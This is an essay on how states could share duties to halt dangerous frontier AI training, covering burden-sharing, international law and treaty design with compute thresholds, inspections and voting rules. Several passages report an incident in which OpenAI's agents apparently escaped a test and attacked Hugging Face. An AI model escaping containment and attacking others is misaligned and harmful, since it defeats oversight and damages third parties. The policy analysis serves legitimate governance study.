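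### Coalitions of the obligated

A and B might not need a formal council to work together. They could form one of the "coalitions of the obligated" that Erskine calls for when existing organisations can't respond effectively. She first used the term for responses to mass atrocities. Members of such a coalition ought to take part, while joining a coalition of the willing is optional.

Australia can't halt climate change or a pandemic on its own, but Erskine argues that this doesn't excuse it from acting, because states can create the abilities they need by working together.

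Her reasoning requires only a grave danger that no state can deal with alone, so it applies to AI even though she counts AI as only "arguably" an existential threat. The condition about existing organisations is harder to meet. The UN's scientific panel can already assess evidence about AI, so governments don't need a new coalition for that. But no organisation can stop dangerous training in the United States or China over their objections, so a halt meets the condition.

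Calling these coalitions "obligated" makes clear that C can't escape its duty just by declining to join, but it doesn't give the others any power over C.

### Grounds for dividing the burden

States in a coalition still have to decide who does what and who pays. *Distributing states duties* (Collins 2016) argues that agents acquire duties from many sources, including causing harm and being able to help. *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith 2015) lists others, such as having benefited from an injustice, and examines how they apply to group agents. For AI, a state's capacity, its contribution to the risk and how much it benefits all matter, and these vary between states.

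| | Capacity | Contribution to the risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with frontier developers, such as the United States and China | Can stop training at home | Largest | Profits, tax revenue and power |
| Chip-producing states, such as the Netherlands | Can withhold chips or the machines that make them | Indirect, by supplying equipment | Export earnings |
| States with neither, such as Kenya | Can host talks, train inspectors and vote at the UN | Little or none | Use of AI products |

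All three grounds suggest that states with frontier developers should bear most of the burden, but the grounds conflict over the chip producers. The Netherlands contributes to the risk only indirectly, but hardly any other state could do as much to slow frontier training, because chipmakers depend on ASML's machines.

We can reduce the conflict by separating who should act from who should pay. Capacity mostly determines who has to act, while contribution and benefit are better guides to who should pay. The Netherlands might therefore have a duty to withhold chipmaking machines, while states with frontier developers compensate it for the lost sales.

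Schwenkenbecher also thinks that capacity affects how much members should do and which tasks they should take on. She says those best able to initiate joint action have the most stringent duties to do so. A small country could therefore have a demanding duty. If all three AI powers trust Norway more than they trust each other, for example, Norway may have to call the first meeting.

Benefiting from AI is not enough to give a state the duty that Collins and Lawford-Smith mention, which is to return benefits that result from injustice. A Kenyan hospital that uses an AI model to read X-rays gains from the technology without having wronged anyone. It is easier to argue that a state has benefited from injustice if its companies profited by endangering people abroad who had no say in it.

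States' contributions to the risk can also change quickly. A state that began frontier training last year may have added little to the risk so far but could add more than any other state next year. If states divided the burden only by past contributions, that state would bear very little of it.

Each state then has to divide its share among its members. Collins notes that a state has some control over how such costs fall on them. State A could charge its AI companies for inspections instead of charging all taxpayers.

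### Whether to cover a share that somebody refuses to pay

Suppose inspecting all three states costs 90 a year and a fair share is 30 each. C lets the inspectors in but refuses to pay. A and B could pay only their fair shares, leaving a gap of 30, or take up the slack by paying 45 each.

What A and B owe depends partly on what 60 would buy. If it would pay for two thirds of the inspections and these would do some good, each owes at least 30. *Distributive Justice and Distributed Obligations* (2018) calls this an "incremental good" case and argues that members have an unconditional obligation to contribute in such cases. But if anything less than the full programme is useless, paying 30 each would waste 60. A and B would then have to choose between paying 45 each and paying nothing.

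The main argument for fair shares is that C's wrongdoing shouldn't add to the burden on A and B. They have done what they would have had to do if everybody had cooperated, and contributing another 15 each would be generosity. The philosopher Liam Murphy defends the more general view that other people's failure to help doesn't increase the sacrifice morality can demand of us.

Taking up the slack can also encourage more refusals. If C knows that the others will cover its share, it has no financial reason to pay next year. B may notice this and stop paying too. A would then face the whole bill of 90, three times its fair share.

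The argument for taking up the slack is that somebody else would suffer if A and B didn't. Suppose that three people pass a pond in which three children are drowning. One of them walks away, and the other two save one child each. These two can't let the third child drown just because they have already done their share. They have a legitimate complaint against the person who left, but the child did nothing to deserve the consequences. The people endangered by uninspected training are in the same position as the child.

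If an earthquake had emptied C's treasury, it would seem reasonable for A and B to pay 45 each. The inspections are just as necessary when C can pay but refuses, so it seems reasonable for A and B to pay the same amount, though in that case each can demand 15 back from C.

So A and B should pay 45 each if they can easily afford it, and try to recover the money later. Although C should in fairness bear the cost eventually, that is a poor reason to leave dangerous training uninspected until it does. The worry that covering for C will encourage refusals is more serious, because the bill comes every year. A and B can reduce that risk by penalizing refusal, for example by taking away C's say in how the inspections work.

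There is still a limit to how much each state owes. Rescuers don't have to swim until they drown, and a poor state might not be able to pay 90 alone. But for a state that spends billions on AI, even three times its fair share of an inspection budget might be a small sacrifice. While B is undecided, A should offer to pay 45 if B does the same, because the programme needs all 90 and A's money would be wasted if B paid nothing.

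The sums change if fair shares are unequal. If states pay in proportion to how much they contribute to the risk, A might owe 45, B 30 and C 15. If C refuses to pay, the gap is only 15, and A and B could cover it in the same proportions by paying 54 and 36. States may also disagree about what is fair. C could say that as a latecomer it owes nothing, so it isn't refusing to pay its share. A and B might have to pay for the inspections before they settle that argument.

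Taking up the slack works for money, and to some extent for inspectors and diplomacy, but not for restraint.

### Whether shared duties let governments off

Critics worry that shared duties give governments an excuse not to act. If all governments share the duty to control frontier AI, any one of them can say it is waiting for the others.

Aas shows how this could happen in a towing company whose staff don't care about their jobs. None of them works or checks whether the others would. If each had to do their part only when the others were doing theirs, nobody would have to do anything. Aas calls this ridiculous, and says that members must therefore have some duties that don't depend on what the others are doing. On his account, A still has a duty to be ready even if B and C are unwilling.

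The criticism is fair when a leader says only that the international community must act. It is weaker when the leader also says what each government must do, because we can then check whether A has made B an offer, passed the necessary law and paid its share of the inspection costs, even if B and C have done nothing.

Shared duties needn't let members escape blame either. Schwenkenbecher thinks that when bystanders fail to stop an attack they could have stopped together, each is guilty of failing in a joint duty. Björnsson allows that no individual had an obligation to contribute, but if the fish die because the three people cared too little, he still thinks they share the blame.

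People can also treat a shared duty as a reason to do more. Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* describes an "activist's perspective" that is common among people who work hard to solve problems like climate change. They think "we" are obliged to solve the problem because together we can do so without giving up too much. This suggests that believing in shared duties doesn't by itself make people passive, though activists may be unusually conscientious.

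The case is harder when more states could help than are needed. If twenty rich countries could each pay for the inspections, each might expect another to do it. Aas isn't sure whether the likelihood of extra help should reduce what a member owes, or whether this is just another way for members to excuse each other. Governments can avoid the problem by agreeing on shares in advance. Until they do, each should at least offer an amount and ask the others to match it, since a government that merely expects another to pay doesn't know whether any will.

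## What international law requires of states and organisations

Governments that haven't agreed on how to share the burden of controlling AI may still have legal duties to act. International lawyers decide who has such duties by asking whether a group is a legal person, meaning that it can have rights and duties of its own under international law, rather than whether it can weigh moral reasons. Every state is a legal person, so North Korea, which Collins doubts can weigh moral reasons, has the same basic legal duties as Norway.

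### Who can have legal duties

Many intergovernmental organisations are legal persons too. In September 1948 Zionist militants in Jerusalem shot dead Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat mediating for the UN. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether the UN could itself claim compensation from the government responsible. The UN Charter doesn't say whether the organisation is an international legal person. The Court inferred in its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion that it must be, because it couldn't otherwise do the work states had given it. The Court added that this didn't make the UN a state, and that the UN's rights and duties depended on its purposes and functions.

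Israel wasn't yet a UN member, so it could have objected that it wasn't bound by other states' decision to create the UN. The Court held that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create a legal person that non-members also had to recognise. A council founded by A, B and C would have a weaker claim to recognition by a fourth state.

The Court decided whether the UN was a legal person by looking at what it was for, whereas philosophers such as Collins decide whether a group is a moral agent by looking at how it makes decisions. An organisation could therefore be a legal person even if its moral agency was in doubt.

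Unlike states, the international community isn't a legal person, and nobody can take it to court for failing to act. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice said that states owe some duties, such as the duty not to commit genocide, to "the international community as a whole". Lawyers call these duties *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all", but each state bears them individually.

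These duties are special because any state can object to a breach, even one that did it no harm. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya, who live thousands of miles from The Gambia. If states owed everyone a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, Kenya could complain about unsafe training in the United States before anyone in Kenya was hurt. It isn't settled which duties have this status. In July 2026 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, decided to study the question.

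### What the Court said about climate change

*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) sets out states' duties on climate change. All 15 judges supported the opinion, which the court issued in July 2025. It isn't binding, but Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on states' legal obligations* calls it an authoritative interpretation of the law. It is the best recent guide to what states owe when they jointly endanger one another.

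The first duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court held that this duty covers global dangers to which every state contributes, as well as direct damage across a border, as when a factory pollutes a neighbour's river. Some governments had argued that it covers only direct damage. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court also found that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole.

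How much a state has to do depends on the standard of due diligence, which roughly means taking reasonable care. A state breaks the law if it fails to use the means reasonably available to it, not merely because harm occurs. It has to make suitable rules and enforce them, keep up with the science, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. More capable states have to do more. This standard avoids the problem that "ought implies can" creates for bolder moral claims, because it never requires one state to produce a result that only several states can produce together.

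The Court also held that states have a duty to cooperate to protect the environment, because uncoordinated efforts "may not lead to a meaningful result". Collins gives a similar reason for the duty to organise. Under the duty to cooperate, each state must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. The Court didn't need to say that the world's states had a duty as a group.

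States can meet a duty to cooperate without reaching agreement. But in the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice said that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they aren't if one side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. If the duty applied to AI, a state could reject a particular treaty but couldn't refuse to discuss the subject.

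The duties to prevent harm and to cooperate belong to customary international law, which develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. UNRIC's *Climate* points out that these duties therefore bind states that never joined the climate treaties. The Court said that such a state can fulfil them by cooperating in an equivalent way, but must then show that its policies meet the standard.

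### The argument that states already have to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this danger exists, so they start from the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

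Although the Rio declaration was about the environment, Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is now a general principle that also covers dangerous technologies, because governments have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They acknowledge that other lawyers disagree.

There is also disagreement about whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to. If it only permits action, a government that banned a risky AI product could cite the principle when a trading partner complained, but it wouldn't have to ban anything. Druzin and colleagues favour the stronger reading. They cite a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that due diligence requires states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

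Druzin and colleagues use the right to life to show what states have to do. Governments must not kill people arbitrarily, and must protect people from threats that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect to a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. It requires states to license and supervise dangerous activities, and to investigate when people die. By analogy, a state would have to supervise frontier AI training even if a private company carried it out. Druzin and colleagues don't propose any particular form of AI regulation.

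Critics say that strict regulation would sacrifice AI's large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability.

The ICJ's climate opinion gives little support to their first step, the claim that precaution creates the duty. The court listed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret other rules, so precaution can affect how careful a state has to be once it has a duty.

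The right to life is a better foundation, since it already requires states to control dangers created by private actors, but the case law is less favourable than it first appears. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But a majority of the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. The United States could make the same argument about AI, at least until the danger was much closer.

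### Whether the duties extend to AI

Uncertainty about the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself rule out a duty to prevent one. The ICJ considers both how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm expressly cover a low probability of disaster. Uncertainty has more effect on how much states must do. The Court demanded a "stringent" standard of care for the climate because the risk was "indisputably established", and it could rely on decades of scientific reports. For AI, the law might require governments to test models and share warnings well before it required them to halt training.

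The standard could also differ between dangers. After the Hugging Face breach, no government can plausibly call it unforeseeable that a model might escape from a test and attack another company. Governments can dispute the risk of extinction much more easily.

A more serious difficulty is that the Court was discussing the environment, whereas an AI system might damage hospital computers or a power grid. The Commission's 2001 articles apply only to harm that results from the "physical consequences" of an activity. They might cover the release of a biological virus from an AI company's laboratory, but probably not a hacking attack.

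Some older law is broader. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and many sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court cited every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces due diligence to this broader idea, which protects the rights and interests of states in general.

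Penelope Ridings now leads the International Law Commission's study of due diligence. In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she discusses whether the climate opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. If such a duty exists, the United States already has to take reasonable care that its AI companies don't cause such harm abroad. If due diligence is only a standard attached to more specific duties, someone first has to show that there is a specific duty about AI. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), she acknowledges in her first report that this area lacks clarity.

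Governments have been reluctant to accept a duty of due diligence for hacking in particular, a kind of harm that AI agents have already caused. In 2021 Britain said that there wasn't yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

Private companies do most frontier training. OpenAI's conduct isn't the conduct of the United States, and human rights treaties don't directly bind companies, but a government can still break the law by failing to control them. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that the ICJ reached this conclusion about states that inadequately regulate private actors. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government with no rules for frontier training would be harder to defend than one whose reasonable rules had failed.

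Even if these duties apply to AI, they would be difficult to enforce against the leading AI powers. Druzin and colleagues recommend human rights complaints because courts and committees already exist to hear them. But China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States hasn't accepted its procedure for individual complaints. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. An opinion wouldn't force anyone to stop training AI, but it could settle much of the argument about whether the duties apply.

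### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Court could interpret states' climate duties in light of detailed treaties. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments negotiated it within the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU). The negotiations took about two years and involved trade-offs to reach consensus, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

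The Council of Europe's AI convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its members must apply its principles to public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the same principles or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU says it will apply the principles to companies through its existing AI Act.

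The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and members needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much frontier training would therefore fall outside it until the developer released the model. The convention might cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, but only if the state concerned had joined.

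Members must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, though each decides for itself. Druzin and colleagues add that the convention doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction. A state could comply fully with the convention and still allow the training that A, B and C ought to stop.

The convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The EU isn't a Council of Europe member state, so all three of the required member-state ratifications are still missing. The United States signed in 2024 but hasn't ratified, and China hasn't signed.

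Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed the convention but not ratified it must avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it won't join. The convention's principles are so general that it is hard to think of ordinary AI training that would do this. Portfolio quotes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mostly lets governments express support. Once it is in force, a conference of its members would interpret it and monitor compliance but could not impose penalties.

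### Who answers for a joint breach

A stronger treaty could create a body with the power to approve training. Suppose states A, B and C set up such a body, and it approves a training run by a company in B. The AI system escapes and shuts down hospitals in D, a state that hasn't joined the treaty, and D wants compensation.

The International Law Commission has written articles on the responsibility of states (2001) and of international organisations (2011). Neither set is a treaty. Courts treat much of the first as customary law, while less practice supports the second. Under both, a state or organisation is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international duties. If the duty of prevention covers AI, the answer to D's claim depends on what went wrong.

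| What went wrong | Who is probably responsible to D |
|---|---|
| Everyone took reasonable care, but the system escaped | Nobody |
| The treaty body overlooked an obvious danger | The treaty body, if it owed D a duty of care |
| B hid a failed test from the treaty body | B |
| B ignored new warnings after the clearance | B |
| A and B used the treaty body to get around their own duties | A and B, and perhaps the treaty body |

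It is uncertain whether the treaty body would owe D anything. The treaty's rules on careful review may protect only A, B and C, because D isn't a party. The customary duty of prevention applies to activities in a state's territory or under its control, and a treaty body has no territory.

B keeps its own duty after the clearance, though the clearance would be some evidence that B had taken care. In a comparable human rights case, Ireland seized an aircraft that a company had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, because EU law required Ireland to enforce UN sanctions. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights presumed that Ireland had respected the company's rights, since the EU protected such rights about as well as the Court did. But it said that the presumption would fail if the protection was "manifestly deficient". Similarly, B could reasonably rely on competent reviewers, but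 not on a treaty body that it knew would approve anything.

A and C aren't responsible merely because they belong to the treaty body. The International Tin Council, an organisation that tried to stabilise the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts, and its creditors sued the member states. The British courts held that only the organisation was liable for the debts.

The 2011 articles make an exception for a member state that takes advantage of an organisation's powers to get around one of its own duties. The state is responsible if it causes the organisation to do something that would have breached the duty had the state done it, even if the organisation itself broke no rule. According to the Commission's commentary, getting around a duty implies an intention to avoid it. A government that voted for the clearance in good faith would therefore not be responsible. A government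 that traded votes to get a weak review of its own company's model might be, but D would have trouble proving that it intended to avoid its duty.

If A, B and C had only an informal coalition, the coalition would not be a separate legal person that could be held responsible. Each state would be responsible for its own conduct, including any help it knowingly gave to another state's breach.

### Where the injured state can claim, and how much

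D couldn't sue the treaty body at the ICJ, where only states can be parties, and organisations usually have immunity in national courts. Relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica, where Dutch soldiers had served as UN peacekeepers, sued the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts. The courts held that the UN was immune, but in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court found the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men who had taken refuge in the peacekeepers' compound. It set the liability at 10% of the damages because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if the soldiers had let them stay.

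If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can pursue any of them, but can't recover more than it lost. Australia, New Zealand and Britain once jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru, where phosphate mining ruined much of the land. Nauru sued only Australia, and in 1992 the ICJ allowed the case to proceed. Australia settled for A$107 million, and the other two states each contributed A$12 million towards it. But the Court won't decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that hasn't consented to its jurisdiction. D might therefore be unable to sue A for helping B unless B also consented.

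B and the treaty body could also have committed different wrongful acts that led to the same harm, for example if B hid a failed test and the reviewers overlooked other obvious signs of danger. The Commission's articles give little guidance on how to divide reparation in such cases. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), written by a group of academics led by André Nollkaemper, would generally let the victim claim full reparation from any one of the states or organisations that wrongfully contributed to an injury, if the injury can't be divided between them. That state or organisation could then seek contributions from the others.

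Suppose the damage to D's hospitals is 900 million, B and the treaty body are equally at fault, and the treaty body has only 100 million. If each owes half, D receives 450 million from B and 100 million from the treaty body, which leaves 350 million unpaid. If each owes the full amount, D can recover all 900 million from B. The second rule is better for D, and fair enough if B can afford it, but it gives states a reason not to join a treaty body whose mistakes they might have to pay for. The *Guiding Principles* are also a scholarly proposal, so no court has to follow them.

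Under the 2011 articles, an organisation's members have to help it pay what it owes only as far as its rules require. If the treaty doesn't oblige the members, A, B and C, to contribute, D could have a valid claim against the treaty body and still not be paid.

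## What a frontier AI treaty would have to contain

If the treaty obliged A, B and C to cover the treaty body's debts, D would get its money. Governments could also agree in advance on other matters, such as who has to stop training, who decides when they must stop, who checks that they have, and what happens to a state that refuses. Each of these clauses can remove an obstacle to acting together, but a badly drafted one can leave it in place.

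### The published designs

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described four possible institutions: a commission to establish what scientists agree on, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. They warned that the standard-setting organisation might struggle to attract members and to keep up with the technology. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

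The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, potentially for decades. They offer the text as an illustration and admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

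The other proposals are sketches. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call asked UN members only to explore creating an institution, an idea the UN secretary-general has endorsed, as WAM reports. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and keep them from adversaries. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) suggests an organisation whose only initial aim would be to prevent a global AI catastrophe, because states disagree about most other goals.

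| | Who belongs | Who decides | What triggers action | What a state that refuses faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, by consensus | The amount of computing used in training | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
| September 2026 call | UN member states | Still open | Capability thresholds that nobody has yet defined | Still open |
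| Amodei's coalition | Democracies | Member governments | Failed safety tests | Adversaries get no advanced chips |
| Bayer | All states and the largest AI companies | Governments can veto basic standards | Signs of a dangerous or uncontrolled system | Loss of something that AI developers need |

### Who has to join, and when the treaty starts

State A doesn't want to stop before B and C do. The treaty can solve this with an entry-into-force clause under which no state has to stop until all three have ratified. A then risks little by ratifying first, and the three states' conditional offers to stop become duties that begin on the same day.

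But any of the three can keep the treaty from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later some of them, including the United States and China, still haven't. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty of 1997, avoided this problem by requiring 55 members to ratify, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's emissions. It entered into force in 2005, but without the United States, which was then the world's largest emitter.

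An AI treaty could instead take effect in stages. Reporting and inspections could begin once any two of A, B and C had joined, and the halt could begin once all three had. If C delayed, A and B could use the time to learn how to inspect each other.

A treaty between just the United States and China might buy time to bring in other states. In rough estimates from 2025, Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months from catching up if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. The draft gives members 120 days after entry into force to find their AI chips and gather them in declared facilities, but it has no clause on how the agreement enters into force.

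The treaty also needs the states that make chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, but it isn't a UN member and China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by that treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

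A coalition of democracies would be easier to assemble, because its members already trust one another and host much of the chip industry. Ryan objects that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which are often outside the coalition, and that states are less likely to follow rules they didn't help write. Many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics, but Amodei's plan includes them only as recipients of benefits.

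The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join because any country could escape them by joining. But if a coalition restricts C's access to chips and excludes C because of its political system, C can't escape the restrictions by stopping dangerous training. The restrictions then give C no reason to stop, and may encourage it to build its own chip industry. China has already objected to such groups. When the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, a Chinese spokesperson opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

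Bayer would admit the largest AI companies as members alongside states. She argues that companies can agree on technical standards more easily than rival governments can, and that open membership is better than hidden lobbying. Including companies could help with writing tests, but giving them a vote on whether their own training must stop would be riskier. Her plan reserves the veto over basic standards for governments, though if each government had that veto, any one of them could block a standard.

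### A body that can decide

Once the treaty is in force, somebody has to decide whether a particular kind of training must stop. If states vote separately on connected questions, the results can contradict each other. States can avoid this by writing the conditions for stopping into the treaty, letting experts decide whether those conditions are met, and never voting separately on whether to stop.

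Deadlock is harder to avoid. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council consisting at first of the United States and China takes every major decision by consensus. Whether that is dangerous depends on what happens when the two disagree, which varies between clauses:

- **Very large training runs.** The agreement itself bans these, so the ban continues if the Council can't agree.
- **Medium-sized training runs.** An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve these in writing, so disagreement prevents the training.
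- **Inspections of suspicious sites.** Both Council members must agree to an inspection, so disagreement protects the suspect.

The last rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. When a member asks for a surprise inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours.

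The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a similar default for trade disputes. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A, B and C could likewise let an expert panel's finding stand unless all three governments rejected it. B and C could not then block a stop, even together.

The WTO also shows how a state can get around such a rule. Appointing judges to its appeals body requires ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the body stopped working in 2019. An AI treaty should therefore let experts and inspectors stay in office until somebody replaces them.

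This rule gives a mistaken panel a lot of power, because one government can stop the other two from overturning the panel's decision. It would help if findings expired after six months unless the panel renewed them, and if states could appeal to a second panel with different members.

Emergencies call for an even faster procedure. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the coalition's technical body tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft doesn't make clear whether one Council member could veto the change within the 30 days. If so, the emergency power would do little to constrain the United States or China.

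The Council could also amend the whole agreement without the consent of other members. This would keep the treaty adaptable, but countries such as Kenya or Brazil would have to accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed on.

### A line that everyone knows in advance

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. That kind of uncertainty made cooperation fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but a treaty can set a precise limit. If every state knows that it will lose its chip supply by crossing that limit, each has a reason to stay within it, even if the real danger starts somewhere else.

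Scher and colleagues base their limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The draft deliberately sets the upper limit low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much compute. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser wouldn't have to prove what a government or company intended.

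Inspectors can measure computing before a model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding training methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Training it on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years now but about a week then.

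A fixed limit would therefore become too high within a few years. The treaty body could keep lowering it, but would then eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. They dislike this solution but see no other way to make a limit last.

The September call refers to thresholds of capability rather than computing. Capability is more closely tied to risk, but an evaluator can test for it only once a system has it. Amodei's plan uses both measures. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing would undergo independent tests for four dangers, and governments could block or reverse the release of those that failed. But waiting until release to apply the rules may be too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to released models wouldn't have covered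 them. A treaty could use computing to decide which projects need testing and require developers to repeat the tests during training.

The wording of the rule also determines what happens when the experts are split. If training that exceeds the limit must stop unless they find its safeguards adequate, then training stops when they disagree. If it may continue unless they find the safeguards inadequate, then it continues when they disagree. The first version suits a danger that might be irreversible, though it also gives a government that wants to hold back its rivals a reason to keep the experts divided.

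The UN's scientific panel could supply the expertise, but it can only advise, so a treaty would have to give it new powers or set up another panel. Ho and colleagues expected political interference even in a purely advisory commission. Experts who could shut down a project worth billions would face much greater pressure.

### Finding out who has stopped

If state A would stop once it was confident that state B had stopped, A needs evidence of what B is doing. Company reports, government declarations, inspections, national intelligence and whistleblowers can all provide such evidence. The sooner these sources reveal cheating, the more easily an agreement between impatient states can survive. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

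Governments often lack the information that a treaty would require them to share. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The Chinese government has more authority over companies but divides it among several agencies. The treaty must therefore first oblige each state to make its companies report to the government.

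The treaty should also set deadlines for investigating suspected violations. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that another member suspects of cheating must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The whole process could take less than a week, whereas the world waited 17 years for confirmation of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The draft also bans retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum, because a few engineers may know about a secret project long before satellites could detect it.

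The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, but the draft doesn't guarantee other members the same access. Those members would be restraining themselves based partly on assurances from the two states with the most to gain from cheating.

### Naming each state's duties

A treaty can specify exactly what each government has to do. When the experts report that training has crossed the limit, states A, B and C would each have to order their companies to stop within, say, two days. States that produce chips would have to suspend deliveries to anyone who continued. Other members might have to lend inspectors or close their own data centres to companies seeking to train elsewhere.

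The treaty also has to settle what happens if one state fails to do its part. Otherwise, general treaty law would probably let A and B resume training as soon as C seriously broke the agreement, and the halt could end within days. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows any member to suspend its own duties if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example.

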